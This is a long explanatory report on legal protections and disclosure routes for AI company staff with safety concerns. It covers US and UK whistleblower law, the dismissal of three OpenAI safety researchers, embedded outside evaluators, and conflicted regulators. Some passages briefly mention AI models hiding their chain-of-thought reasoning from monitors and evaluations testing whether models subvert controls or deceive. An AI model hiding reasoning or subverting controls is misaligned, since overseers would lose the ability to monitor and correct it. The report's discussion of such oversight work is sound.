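Boutris and Peters worked for the government, and federal law expressly protects the right of federal employees to give information to Congress. No general statute gives employees of private companies the same protection. The First Amendment does not help them much either, because it restricts the government, not private employers. Corruptly obstructing a congressional investigation is a crime, but only the Justice Department can prosecute it, and a prosecution would not restore a dismissed witness's job.

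Congress has spread whistleblower protections for private-sector employees across at least 18 statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law*. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* notes that none is specifically for the technology industry. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports to Congress, but only those about fraud. The Occupational Safety and Health Act protects complaints about dangers to workers, which seldom include the danger an AI model poses to the public. It also gives a dismissed employee only 30 days to file a retaliation complaint.

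The law on federal contractors may help more AI staff. It protects employees of companies with federal contracts or grants who tell a member or committee of Congress about certain kinds of wrongdoing, including "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A danger can qualify even if it breaks no law. Employees have three years to complain to an inspector general about retaliation, according to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing*.

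In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But some government agreements do not legally count as contracts, and an employer might argue that the danger was unrelated to the government's work. An employee would need a lawyer to check both points before relying on this law.

State law also protects some disclosures to legislators. New York's section 740 covers reports to Congress and to elected local bodies such as the New York City Council, on the same conditions as reports to other public bodies. In California, section 1102.5 is a safer basis than SB 53 for testifying to Congress about lawbreaking.

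The engineer in California could therefore report the missing test to the state attorney general first, and offer to testify if a committee opens an inquiry. The protection for that report would not extend to a separate conversation with a senator's aide, so the engineer should find out which law covers that conversation before having it.

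## What happens when staff turn to lawyers, outside researchers or the press?

Lawyers, outside researchers and journalists cannot make the company run the missing test, but they can help an employee reach somebody who can, check whether the concern is sound, or put the company under public pressure. The law protects conversations with a lawyer much more than conversations with a researcher or journalist. The engineer needs a lawyer who represents the engineer, not the company, to find out which law covers a conversation before having it.

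### What a lawyer can keep secret

In the United States, legal privilege lets a client keep a confidential conversation with a lawyer out of court if its purpose was to get legal advice. It normally covers a first consultation, even if the lawyer never takes the case. It does not cover advice on how to commit a crime or fraud.

Attorney-client privilege protects what the engineer and a lawyer say to each other, but not the underlying facts. If the company's lawyers later ask the engineer under oath whether anyone ran the test, the engineer cannot refuse to answer on the grounds that they discussed it with a lawyer. Giving a lawyer a copy of a test record does not make the record privileged either.

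Employees can also lose the privilege through carelessness. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development Company*, a 2011 California case, an employee emailed her lawyer from a work account after her employer had warned that it might monitor the account. The court held that the emails were not privileged, and compared sending them to consulting a lawyer loudly in the employer's conference room with the door open. Employees can also lose the privilege by forwarding a lawyer's advice to a friend or a reporter.

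A lawyer can approach an agency without naming the client. The engineer's lawyer might call the California attorney general's office, explain that a client has evidence of a skipped safety test at a large developer, and ask who would handle it. The office could then send its questions through the lawyer. At the SEC, someone who wants to send an anonymous tip and remain eligible for an award must use a lawyer, who checks the person's identity and submits the tip. The SEC learns the person's name only later, before it pays the award.

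A court could order the lawyer to reveal the client's name, because a name is not usually privileged in itself. If the employer retaliates, the lawyer's dated copy of the report will at least prove who made it and when.

None of the anti-retaliation laws that might cover the engineer lists the employee's own lawyer as someone to whom a protected report can be made. Federal trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to a lawyer, but it does not prevent a dismissal. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids an employer to punish someone it suspects is about to report lawbreaking to an agency, but SB 53 has no similar wording. A safety engineer who sees a lawyer about a danger that breaks no law would therefore be wise to have the report sent to the attorney general soon afterwards.

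### Groups that help AI staff

Several nonprofits help people who are not ready to approach an agency, or do not know which one to choose.

- Whistleblower Aid provides free legal representation. It represented Frances Haugen, and its lawyers can prepare a disclosure and deliver it to regulators or Congress.
- Psst runs an encrypted online "safe" where technology workers can leave information. Its staff look for people with matching concerns, so that an employee need not come forward alone.
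- The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Karl Koch founded, specialises in AI companies. Its Third Opinion service puts an insider's questions to independent experts, and asks the insider not to include confidential information.

The engineer does not know whether another test covered the same danger. An expert could probably answer that in general terms without learning the name of the company or the model, for example by explaining whether a test for one kind of cyberattack makes a second test redundant. If so, the engineer might have no need to report a danger, though the company would still have broken its published promise.

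Contacting these groups is not a protected disclosure under any of the statutes described so far. Attorney-client privilege depends on whether the employee is asking a lawyer for legal advice, so it is much easier to claim for a consultation with Whistleblower Aid than for a technical question to the AI Whistleblower Initiative. Before giving details, an employee can ask whether they are speaking to a lawyer and whether the conversation is privileged.

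### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute that involved private messages to an outside researcher. The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* report, which *Hindustan Times* republished as "The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs".

Behind this was a disagreement about how AI models reason. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, which humans and monitoring software can read for signs of trouble. Balesni wanted companies to agree not to adopt designs that would hide those steps. He says he discussed a written proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets from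 it before sharing it.

Korbak had a different reason to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and had named Korbak to the team working with METR. METR contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the records. Korbak says he and Greenblatt communicated on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

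The dispute then developed as follows:

- 1 September: The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.
- September: OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. It found disappearing messages turned on in some of their Signal chats with Greenblatt.
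- About a week later: OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.
- 1 October: The dismissals became public. A company spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.
- The following week: The researchers published an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.
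- 9 October: OpenAI's research leaders defended the decision in a public statement.
- 29 October: Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman with 11 sets of questions. They asked for answers by 13 November.

No reply from OpenAI to the House letter is publicly known, and neither is any lawsuit by the researchers.

### What the two sides say

In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the leak and say they never knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says OpenAI was still writing its rules for the METR investigation while he was working on it. Balesni says he kept his managers informed.

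Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked. The letter also says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI says that the researchers broke clear policies and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, it refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter describes. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR each of them had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the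 dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

The two sides agree that OpenAI investigated and dismissed the three, that Korbak's job included working with METR, and that Wang had access to the executive's inbox. They disagree about whether anyone shared confidential information, how clear the rules were, and why OpenAI acted. Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to The Information.

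OpenAI has not published its evidence. It may have good reasons, since the evidence could contain secrets or private details about staff. But Korbak says the company put nothing in writing even to him. That makes it harder for the researchers to rebut the accusation and for their former colleagues to know what to avoid. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers asked exactly what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal.

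### Is an outside safety group a protected recipient?

An employee who gave a group such as METR or Redwood Research confidential information about a danger would probably have no protection for doing so under any of the laws discussed so far. SB 53 covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 cover disclosures to public bodies and people within the organisation. A private research group, even one with expertise in AI, fits none of these categories.

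An employee who warns an outside research group might argue that the group would pass the warning on to a regulator. Boeing's auditors made a similar argument about a newspaper and lost. The federal trade-secret immunity does not help either, because it covers disclosures to officials and lawyers but not to scientists.

An employee who contacts an outside group may still have protection for what they said inside the company. If a safety researcher warned an executive that a planned design created a catastrophic risk, SB 53 could protect that warning. If the company dismissed the researcher, it could argue that it would have done so anyway, for example because of unapproved messages to the outside group. A lawsuit might therefore depend more on whether the company had punished other people for similar messages than on whether the group was a permitted recipient.

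It would be harder to show that SB 53 covers a proposal to avoid certain future designs than a report about an existing model. The company could argue that the employee was debating research policy, not reporting a specific danger. OpenAI describes such debates as a normal part of its work.

The phone inspections matter to anyone who discusses a concern on a personal device. California generally restricts employers' access to employees' personal accounts and messages, but Labor Code section 980 lets employers request material they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation. Employees can refuse, but they may be risking their jobs. An employee whose phone contains messages to a lawyer should say so and ask to speak to that lawyer before unlocking it, because showing the messages voluntarily could waive attorney-client privilege.

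Disappearing messages can also hurt the person who uses them, because they make it difficult to prove later that a conversation contained no secrets. Korbak told the *Journal* that they are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is a reasonable explanation for using them. An employee allowed to talk to an outside researcher would still be better off with written permission that names the approved app and the subjects that are off limits.

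### Evaluators who work inside the company

Companies have started bringing outside evaluators into their offices, which could give staff a permitted way to talk to them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR would receive "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

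Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly challenge those redactions without revealing what was removed. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

An Anthropic employee who discovers that a test was skipped could therefore tell someone who understands the subject, earns no bonus from the launch and can publish a conclusion. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. An employee who fears a manager should check whether the interview would be private before describing anything the manager could trace back to them.

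Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish. It may still persuade Anthropic to fix a problem, but it cannot warn the public without that approval.

OpenAI's arrangement is more restrictive. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI has approved a list of employees the team can talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to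 speak to other employees.

That condition makes the Apollo team a poor choice for an employee with a concern about OpenAI's leadership. Even if the employee intends to speak in confidence, the company might learn of the approach before the conversation has properly begun.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. Requiring independent evidence is sensible, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. An employee on the approved list can help most by telling Apollo which records to request.

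Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week pilot starting in early December to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms:

- OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part.
- OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
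- The complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The last term could matter a great deal to an employee who thinks executives are filtering bad news. The committee can halt a release, and Transluce can also take disputes about access and redactions directly to the committee. But Transluce can pass on only what it finds, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce can talk only to researchers OpenAI has approved.

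In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in one large training run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. So if the engineer with the missing test worked at OpenAI, the problem would not fit well within any assessor's remit. The attorney general would be a better person to tell, because California's law makes the company's published framework binding.

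Staff invited to speak to evaluators also have less legal protection than the invitation may suggest. METR's employees are not Anthropic employees, even though they have company laptops, so they do not fit SB 53's category of "another covered employee" with authority to investigate. They also have no authority over the person reporting. Section 1102.5 has much the same gap.

Staff at Anthropic might have a better argument under section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley if the concern involved fraud. That law covers reports to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. Anthropic has given METR permission to investigate some of its practices, but METR is useful because it does not work for Anthropic in the ordinary sense. No court appears to have decided whether an embedded AI evaluator counts as such a person.

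The company's invitation would still be useful evidence, because an employer that encouraged staff to talk to METR would have trouble defending the dismissal of someone who did so and kept to the permitted subjects. Until the law is clearer, an employee can also report the same concern to a recipient listed in the statute, and keep a copy of the company's instructions about evaluators. That report would not extend legal protection to the conversation with METR, but the employee would not be relying only on the company's goodwill.

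### Contracts that forbid criticism

The press can act when everyone else an employee could tell has a conflict of interest or lacks power, and it has changed one practice at OpenAI. The company used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, although refusing put at risk vested shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Vox reported on the terms that May. Within days Sam Altman apologised, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and promised to change the paperwork. The company then told former employees that it would not enforce their non-disparagement promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

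The story about OpenAI's contract suited the press. Readers could see what was wrong with the contract without understanding AI, and the company could correct it quickly. OpenAI also needed to recruit people who might worry about signing the same terms. A newspaper would find it harder to establish that a skipped test had made a model dangerous, and OpenAI could dispute the science for months.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", as Sayidali and colleagues quote them. Windows Central's *13 former and current OpenAI employees* lists the four commitments they wanted from companies:

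- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away shares;
- to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns with those recipients and the public, while protecting trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should use it first. SB 53 now requires large developers in California to provide an anonymous internal channel, but not to connect staff with an independent organisation. The fourth commitment has no equivalent in Californian law. An employee at a private company who gives confidential safety records to a journalist generally has no protection against dismissal, even if the attorney general has ignored the same information.

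Federal labour law protects some employees who act together to improve their own working conditions, and the protection can extend to speaking to the press. It could cover a joint complaint about a contract that forbids criticism. A warning that a model might help a terrorist is much less likely to qualify, because it concerns the public's safety.

### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Details of their security could help someone steal a model, and test results could show a malicious user which dangerous abilities to look for. Competitors could copy a design without paying for the research. Anthropic says it shows some safety information to evaluators instead of publishing it, because the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

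A leak can make a safety problem worse. Korbak and colleagues say the September article about Astra undermined their effort to get companies to agree on limits. A company that believes a rival has gained an advantage from a less transparent design may feel pressure to adopt one too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the article confused but also worried about starting a race toward such designs.

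These arguments support protecting technical secrets, but not forbidding a former employee to call a company reckless, since doing so reveals no design and gives attackers nothing to use. They also do not justify withholding evidence from an attorney general who can keep it confidential. A company that wants fewer leaks also has a reason to give staff someone they trust to hear their concerns, although even a good internal channel will not satisfy everyone.

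Journalists can promise to keep a source's name secret, and California's shield law generally protects them from being held in contempt for refusing to reveal it. But an employer can look for the source without asking the journalist, as Boeing did with its auditors. A document may also reveal which employee sent it, through its file history or because only a few people had a copy.

If the engineer reported the missing test to the attorney general first, the report would be a protected disclosure and create a dated record. Speaking to a newspaper afterwards could still lead to dismissal or a lawsuit over confidential information. Someone who has already left can't be fired, but is usually still bound by a confidentiality agreement. Jacob Coxon's public warning after leaving Anthropic shows that a former employee can attract attention with an opinion about the whole industry. A journalist checking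 the claim about the missing test would need more specific details, and the engineer should ask a lawyer which ones are safe to give.

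## What if the outside authority has a conflict of its own?

A public body can have the same conflicts as a manager. It may belong to the department that runs the programme, answer to the person accused, rely on the company's staff for its information, or want the company to succeed for the country's sake. The FAA supervisor who protected Southwest Airlines was one official, and the agency could move him. But the conflicts in the following cases came from how the institutions were set up, so a new official would have had them too.

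### A watchdog inside the same department

In September 2002 four people complained to the Defense Department's inspector general, who audits and investigates the department from within. William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Ed Loomis had recently retired from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and Diane Roark had monitored it for the House intelligence committee. They argued that the NSA was wasting money on Trailblazer, a system contractors were building to analyse digital communications. The agency had dropped a cheaper system called ThinThread, which its own staff had designed to mask Americans' data. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, did not sign the complaint but gave information to the inspector general's staff, according to Washingtonian's *Indictment Continues Obama Administration's War on Leaks*.

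The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so one part of the department had to judge another. The auditors still criticized the NSA. POGO's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste* quotes their finding that the NSA might be developing "a less capable" system that would take longer and cost significantly more. This supported much of the complaint about Trailblazer, but it did not prove that ThinThread would have worked. The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017) reports that the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, had rejected ThinThread because lawyers feared it would collect too much American data and would not work on a global scale.

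The Department of Defense Inspector General's auditors could only make recommendations. Their report, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER And THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), records that the NSA initially rejected two of the six recommendations and accepted the others only in part. It also notes that many interviewees asked not to be named because they feared reprisal by management. The report was secret, and the public saw a redacted version only in 2011.

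Drake had also gone to his boss and the NSA's own inspector general, and testified to two congressional inquiries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaks and the Law* (2011). Congress had no stake in Trailblazer's contracts, but its independence did not help ThinThread's developers much. A former congressional aide wrote in Just Security's *Whistleblower Retaliation* that neither intelligence committee followed up when they approached it.

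Drake eventually contacted a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun*, who wrote in articles in 2006 and 2007 that the NSA had abandoned Trailblazer because it was over budget and ineffective. The programme's cost may have led the NSA to end it without any influence from the audit or the press.

In 2007 FBI agents raided the homes of all five. Prosecutors charged only Drake, in 2010, with ten felonies that carried up to 35 years in prison. According to POGO, most of the Espionage Act charges concerned documents connected to his help with the audit. In June 2011 prosecutors dropped the felony charges, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a government computer. *Handling of Drake Leak Case was “Unconscionable,” Court Said* (Aftergood, 2011) quotes the judge calling the case "four years of hell". Drake's government career was over, and he went to work in an Apple store.

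John Crane, a former official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, alleges that his colleagues revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department and may have destroyed evidence, according to The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016). The Justice Department's inspector general later found no evidence that the Pentagon office had improperly destroyed documents. Government Executive's *Pentagon IG Staff Cleared of Misconduct Charges, Anti-Semitism* (2018) reports that the Office of Special Counsel accepted this finding and that Crane disputed the investigators' independence.

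Drake also claimed that the NSA had retaliated against him. The South China Morning Post reported that the Pentagon inspector general's office agreed he was a whistleblower but found no evidence that NSA officials had pursued him for his cooperation. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *Sharp Criticism Follows Rejection of NSA Whistleblower's Retaliation Claim* (2015) objected that the office had reviewed only five months of a ten-year complaint. The Pentagon office was judging a claim that arose from its own audit, and an official of the department that had prosecuted Drake was reviewing the evidence from that prosecution. Both findings may be correct, but an employee has little reason to feel reassured by findings made under such conflicts.

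### When the recipient works for the person accused

Intelligence employees can send an "urgent concern" to Congress through the inspector general of the intelligence community. In 2019 the law gave the inspector general 14 days to decide whether a complaint appeared credible. The Director of National Intelligence then had seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. The director serves under the president, and so has a conflict of interest if the complaint is about the president.

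On 12 August 2019 an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found some signs that the employee favoured a rival candidate but judged the complaint credible. He sent it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August.

Maguire's office asked the Justice Department whether he had to forward the complaint. The Office of Legal Counsel's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that he did not, because the law covered abuses in "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" and a president's diplomatic telephone call was not an intelligence activity. This is a reasonable reading of the words, but the opinion recommended referring possible crimes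 to the Justice Department instead. The department had a conflict too because, according to the complaint, Trump had asked that Ukrainian investigators meet its head, Attorney General William Barr.

On 9 September, Atkinson wrote to the chair and the ranking member of the House intelligence committee (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). He told them that a complaint existed, that he considered it urgent and credible, and that Maguire had not forwarded it, but he did not reveal what it alleged. He also wrote that Maguire was acting in good faith, but that earlier directors had forwarded even complaints that did not meet the legal definition.

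The letter broke the deadlock because it reached people whom the president could not dismiss. The committee's chair, Adam Schiff, belonged to the opposing party and could demand the information it left out. Members of the intelligence committees read the complaint on 25 September, according to NBC New York, a day after the House opened an impeachment inquiry, and the public could read it the next day. The White House also released a summary of the call, so the case no longer depended on an anonymous employee's word. This limited the damage when records showed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Whistleblower contacted Democrats before filing Trump complaint that led to first impeachment*, that the employee had contacted Democrats before filing.

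Roughly 70 inspectors general called the legal opinion "wrong as a matter of law and policy", according to The Washington Times (2019), but the Office of Legal Counsel (2019) stood by its reading. The House impeached Trump and the Senate acquitted him. In April 2020 Trump dismissed Atkinson, who said in a statement to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) and other outlets that it was hard not to connect the dismissal with how he had done his job.

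Congress later gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*. But getting a complaint to Congress can still depend on the office of an official it involves. In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint involving the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard. The acting inspector general found that one allegation did not appear credible and could not assess the other, but the employee still had the right to take both to Congress. To do so, the employee needed instructions from Gabbard's office on handling classified material. Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, reports that the inspector general's office asked for these instructions at least monthly from June.

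Gabbard approved the transfer on 30 January 2026, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026). Associated Press' *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* (2026) reports that her office blamed the delay on the complaint's many classified details and a government shutdown. Senator Mark Warner credited the transfer to six months of pressure from congressional leaders in both parties. The delay may have been innocent, but the law let the accused official's staff control when Congress saw the complaint.

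### Regulators who rely on the company's engineers

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve designs on its behalf. At Boeing, the FAA used to choose these employees itself, and they reported to it. From 2009, Boeing chose them, and they reported to Boeing managers. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this arrangement, overseen by an FAA office with about 45 staff.

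The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's final report on the MAX, published in September 2020, found that several of the authorised employees knew about this test and did not tell the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

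An engineer who took a concern to one of these colleagues was telling someone whose salary and promotion depended on Boeing, though the engineer might have believed that the FAA now knew. Going to the FAA's own staff was safer but not certain to work. The committee described FAA managers overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables.

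MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. After the second crash, China, the European Union and many other countries grounded the aircraft while the FAA still considered it safe to fly. The United States followed on 13 March. The foreign regulators had not relied on Boeing's staff to certify the MAX in the way the FAA had, and they answered to other governments. No insider's disclosure before the crashes is known to have led to a grounding.

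In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to individually approve each manufacturer's employee authorised to check aircraft on its behalf. It also gave those employees direct access to FAA advisers and allowed penalties for managers who interfere with their work. Congress still let the FAA delegate checks to manufacturers. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft far better than most officials could, and flying had become very safe while manufacturers did much of the checking.

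### A regulator that protects a national success

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, was one of Germany's few large technology successes. It joined the country's main share index in September 2018. Earlier that year, employees in Singapore told the company's senior lawyer for Asia, Pav Gill, that a finance manager was faking contracts. Gill started an investigation, but headquarters took control of it, and he left under pressure that autumn. The *Financial Times* received documents about the affair and began publishing articles on it on 30 January 2019.

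BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, responded in February with a two-month ban on new bets against Wirecard's shares, citing the company's importance to the economy. It had never imposed such a ban for a single company before. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several investors, on suspicion of market manipulation. An employee thinking of sending BaFin more evidence would have had good reason to hesitate.

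BaFin also asked a private accounting panel to examine Wirecard's books, but the panel gave most of the work to one person. BaFin supervised Wirecard's bank but not the whole group, which it had classified as a technology company.

National pride explains only part of BaFin's conduct. Munich prosecutors had passed on Wirecard's claim that journalists were trying to extort money from it, and investors had profited from earlier attacks on the company. But the German finance ministry oversees BaFin, and Chancellor Angela Merkel promoted Wirecard's interests on a visit to China in September 2019. A 2020 review by the European Union's securities regulator found that BaFin's frequent reports to the ministry about Wirecard increased the risk of political influence. Some BaFin staff had also traded Wirecard's shares.

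The newspaper kept publishing, and in October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to do a special audit. As at WorldCom, KPMG had not approved the company's earlier accounts. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify a large part of Wirecard's profits. In June the regular auditors, EY, refused to approve the latest accounts because €1.9 billion was missing, and Wirecard collapsed within days. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists that September. BaFin's president lost his job in January 2021.

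### Governments' ties to AI developers

Several of these conflicts could affect a disclosure about AI. Under its July 2025 agreements, the Defense Department buys from four AI developers whose staff might want to warn it. If one of those companies dismissed an employee for reporting a danger in its defence work, the employee would normally complain of retaliation to the department's inspector general, the office that handled the Trailblazer complaint.

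Governments invest in the industry too. State funds from Abu Dhabi have invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's state fund has invested in Anthropic. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, a chipmaker. A similar stake in an AI developer would give federal officials a financial reason to dislike bad news about it.

The federal government also promotes AI openly. The Commerce Department runs a programme to help American companies sell AI abroad, and it contains CAISI, the office best able to understand a technical warning. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and said that AI would be the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". A CAISI official who took up an employee's warning about losing control of a model would contradict the president.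 The official might still do it, as Atkinson did, but it would take some courage.

Congress is less united. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against burdensome rules, but Solender reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on a federal programme to assess AI systems and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". An employee can therefore find legislators in the president's party who disagree with him.

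### What evaluators need from the companies

An outside evaluator needs access to the models, which usually only the developer can grant. A developer might refuse the next request from an evaluator that embarrasses it. METR has a policy of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access and computing credits. Developers also have a say in what embedded evaluators can publish and, at OpenAI, whom they can speak to.

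People may not know that an outside group is funded by the company whose work it helps to assess. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing AI models, and had access to most of them. Epoch's contract prevented it from revealing OpenAI's role until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model's score in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Epoch later said it should have insisted on being more open. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems, but people judging the score needed to know about the funding.

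### Why a tie does not prove that a report will fail

Each of these ties gives an employee a reason for caution, but none shows that a recipient would suppress a report. A military customer has strong reasons to want to know that a model is unreliable, because its own personnel may depend on it. Evaluators have reputations to protect, and a developer that cut off a respected one would attract suspicion. The Pentagon's auditors criticised a programme in their own department. California collects a lot of tax from its technology industry, yet its attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026.

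If every tie disqualified an authority, an employee would also have almost nobody to tell, since nearly every government wants a successful AI industry. It is more useful to ask whether the official with the conflict can stop the report without anyone else learning of it. Maguire could not, because Atkinson told Congress, but Boeing's managers often could, because the FAA did not know what their engineers had seen.

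The engineer with the missing test can reduce this risk by reporting to two offices that answer to different people, such as a federal regulator and California's attorney general, and telling each about the other. The regulator might have good reasons not to act, but it would find it harder to quietly ignore the report if the attorney general's office had a dated copy and might ask about it.

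## How do the rules differ in the United Kingdom and the European Union?

British and European Union law protect staff who take a safety concern to the press, on certain conditions. None of the American laws for private-sector staff described so far does this, so an American engineer who goes to a newspaper has no protection under them, even if every recipient the law lists has a conflict of interest. The British and European rules matter to many AI staff because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and several American developers have offices there and in Paris.

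### Britain's ladder of recipients

The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* created the British system by adding a new part to an older employment law. It covers agency staff and many contractors as well as employees. A disclosure qualifies if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed wrongs. Two that are especially relevant to AI staff are a breach of a legal obligation and a danger to anyone's health or safety.

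The danger doesn't have to be illegal or involve a minimum number of deaths. The legal obligation can also arise under another country's law, so a researcher in London could report that an American parent company had broken California's SB 53. But a disclosure doesn't qualify if making it is a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act, so staff who work on military contracts need advice before they tell anyone outside the company. The worker also has to provide information, such as "nobody ran the March test". A statement like "this company is reckless" is probably only an opinion.

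Under sections 43C to 43H of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, the further the recipient is from the employer, the more a worker generally has to show.

| Recipient | What the worker needs, besides a qualifying disclosure |
|---|---|
| Employer (43C) | Nothing more |
| Legal adviser (43D) | To be getting legal advice at the time |
| Government minister (43E) | An employer that ministers appoint, or a body with members whom ministers appoint |
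| Prescribed person, meaning an official or body on a government list (43F) | A reasonable belief that the matter falls within that recipient's remit and that the information is substantially true |
| Anyone else, including the press (43G) | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, no aim of personal gain, one of three further conditions, and a disclosure that is reasonable in the circumstances |
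| Anyone, about an exceptionally serious failure (43H) | The same belief, no aim of personal gain, a failure that really is exceptionally serious, and a disclosure that is reasonable in the circumstances |

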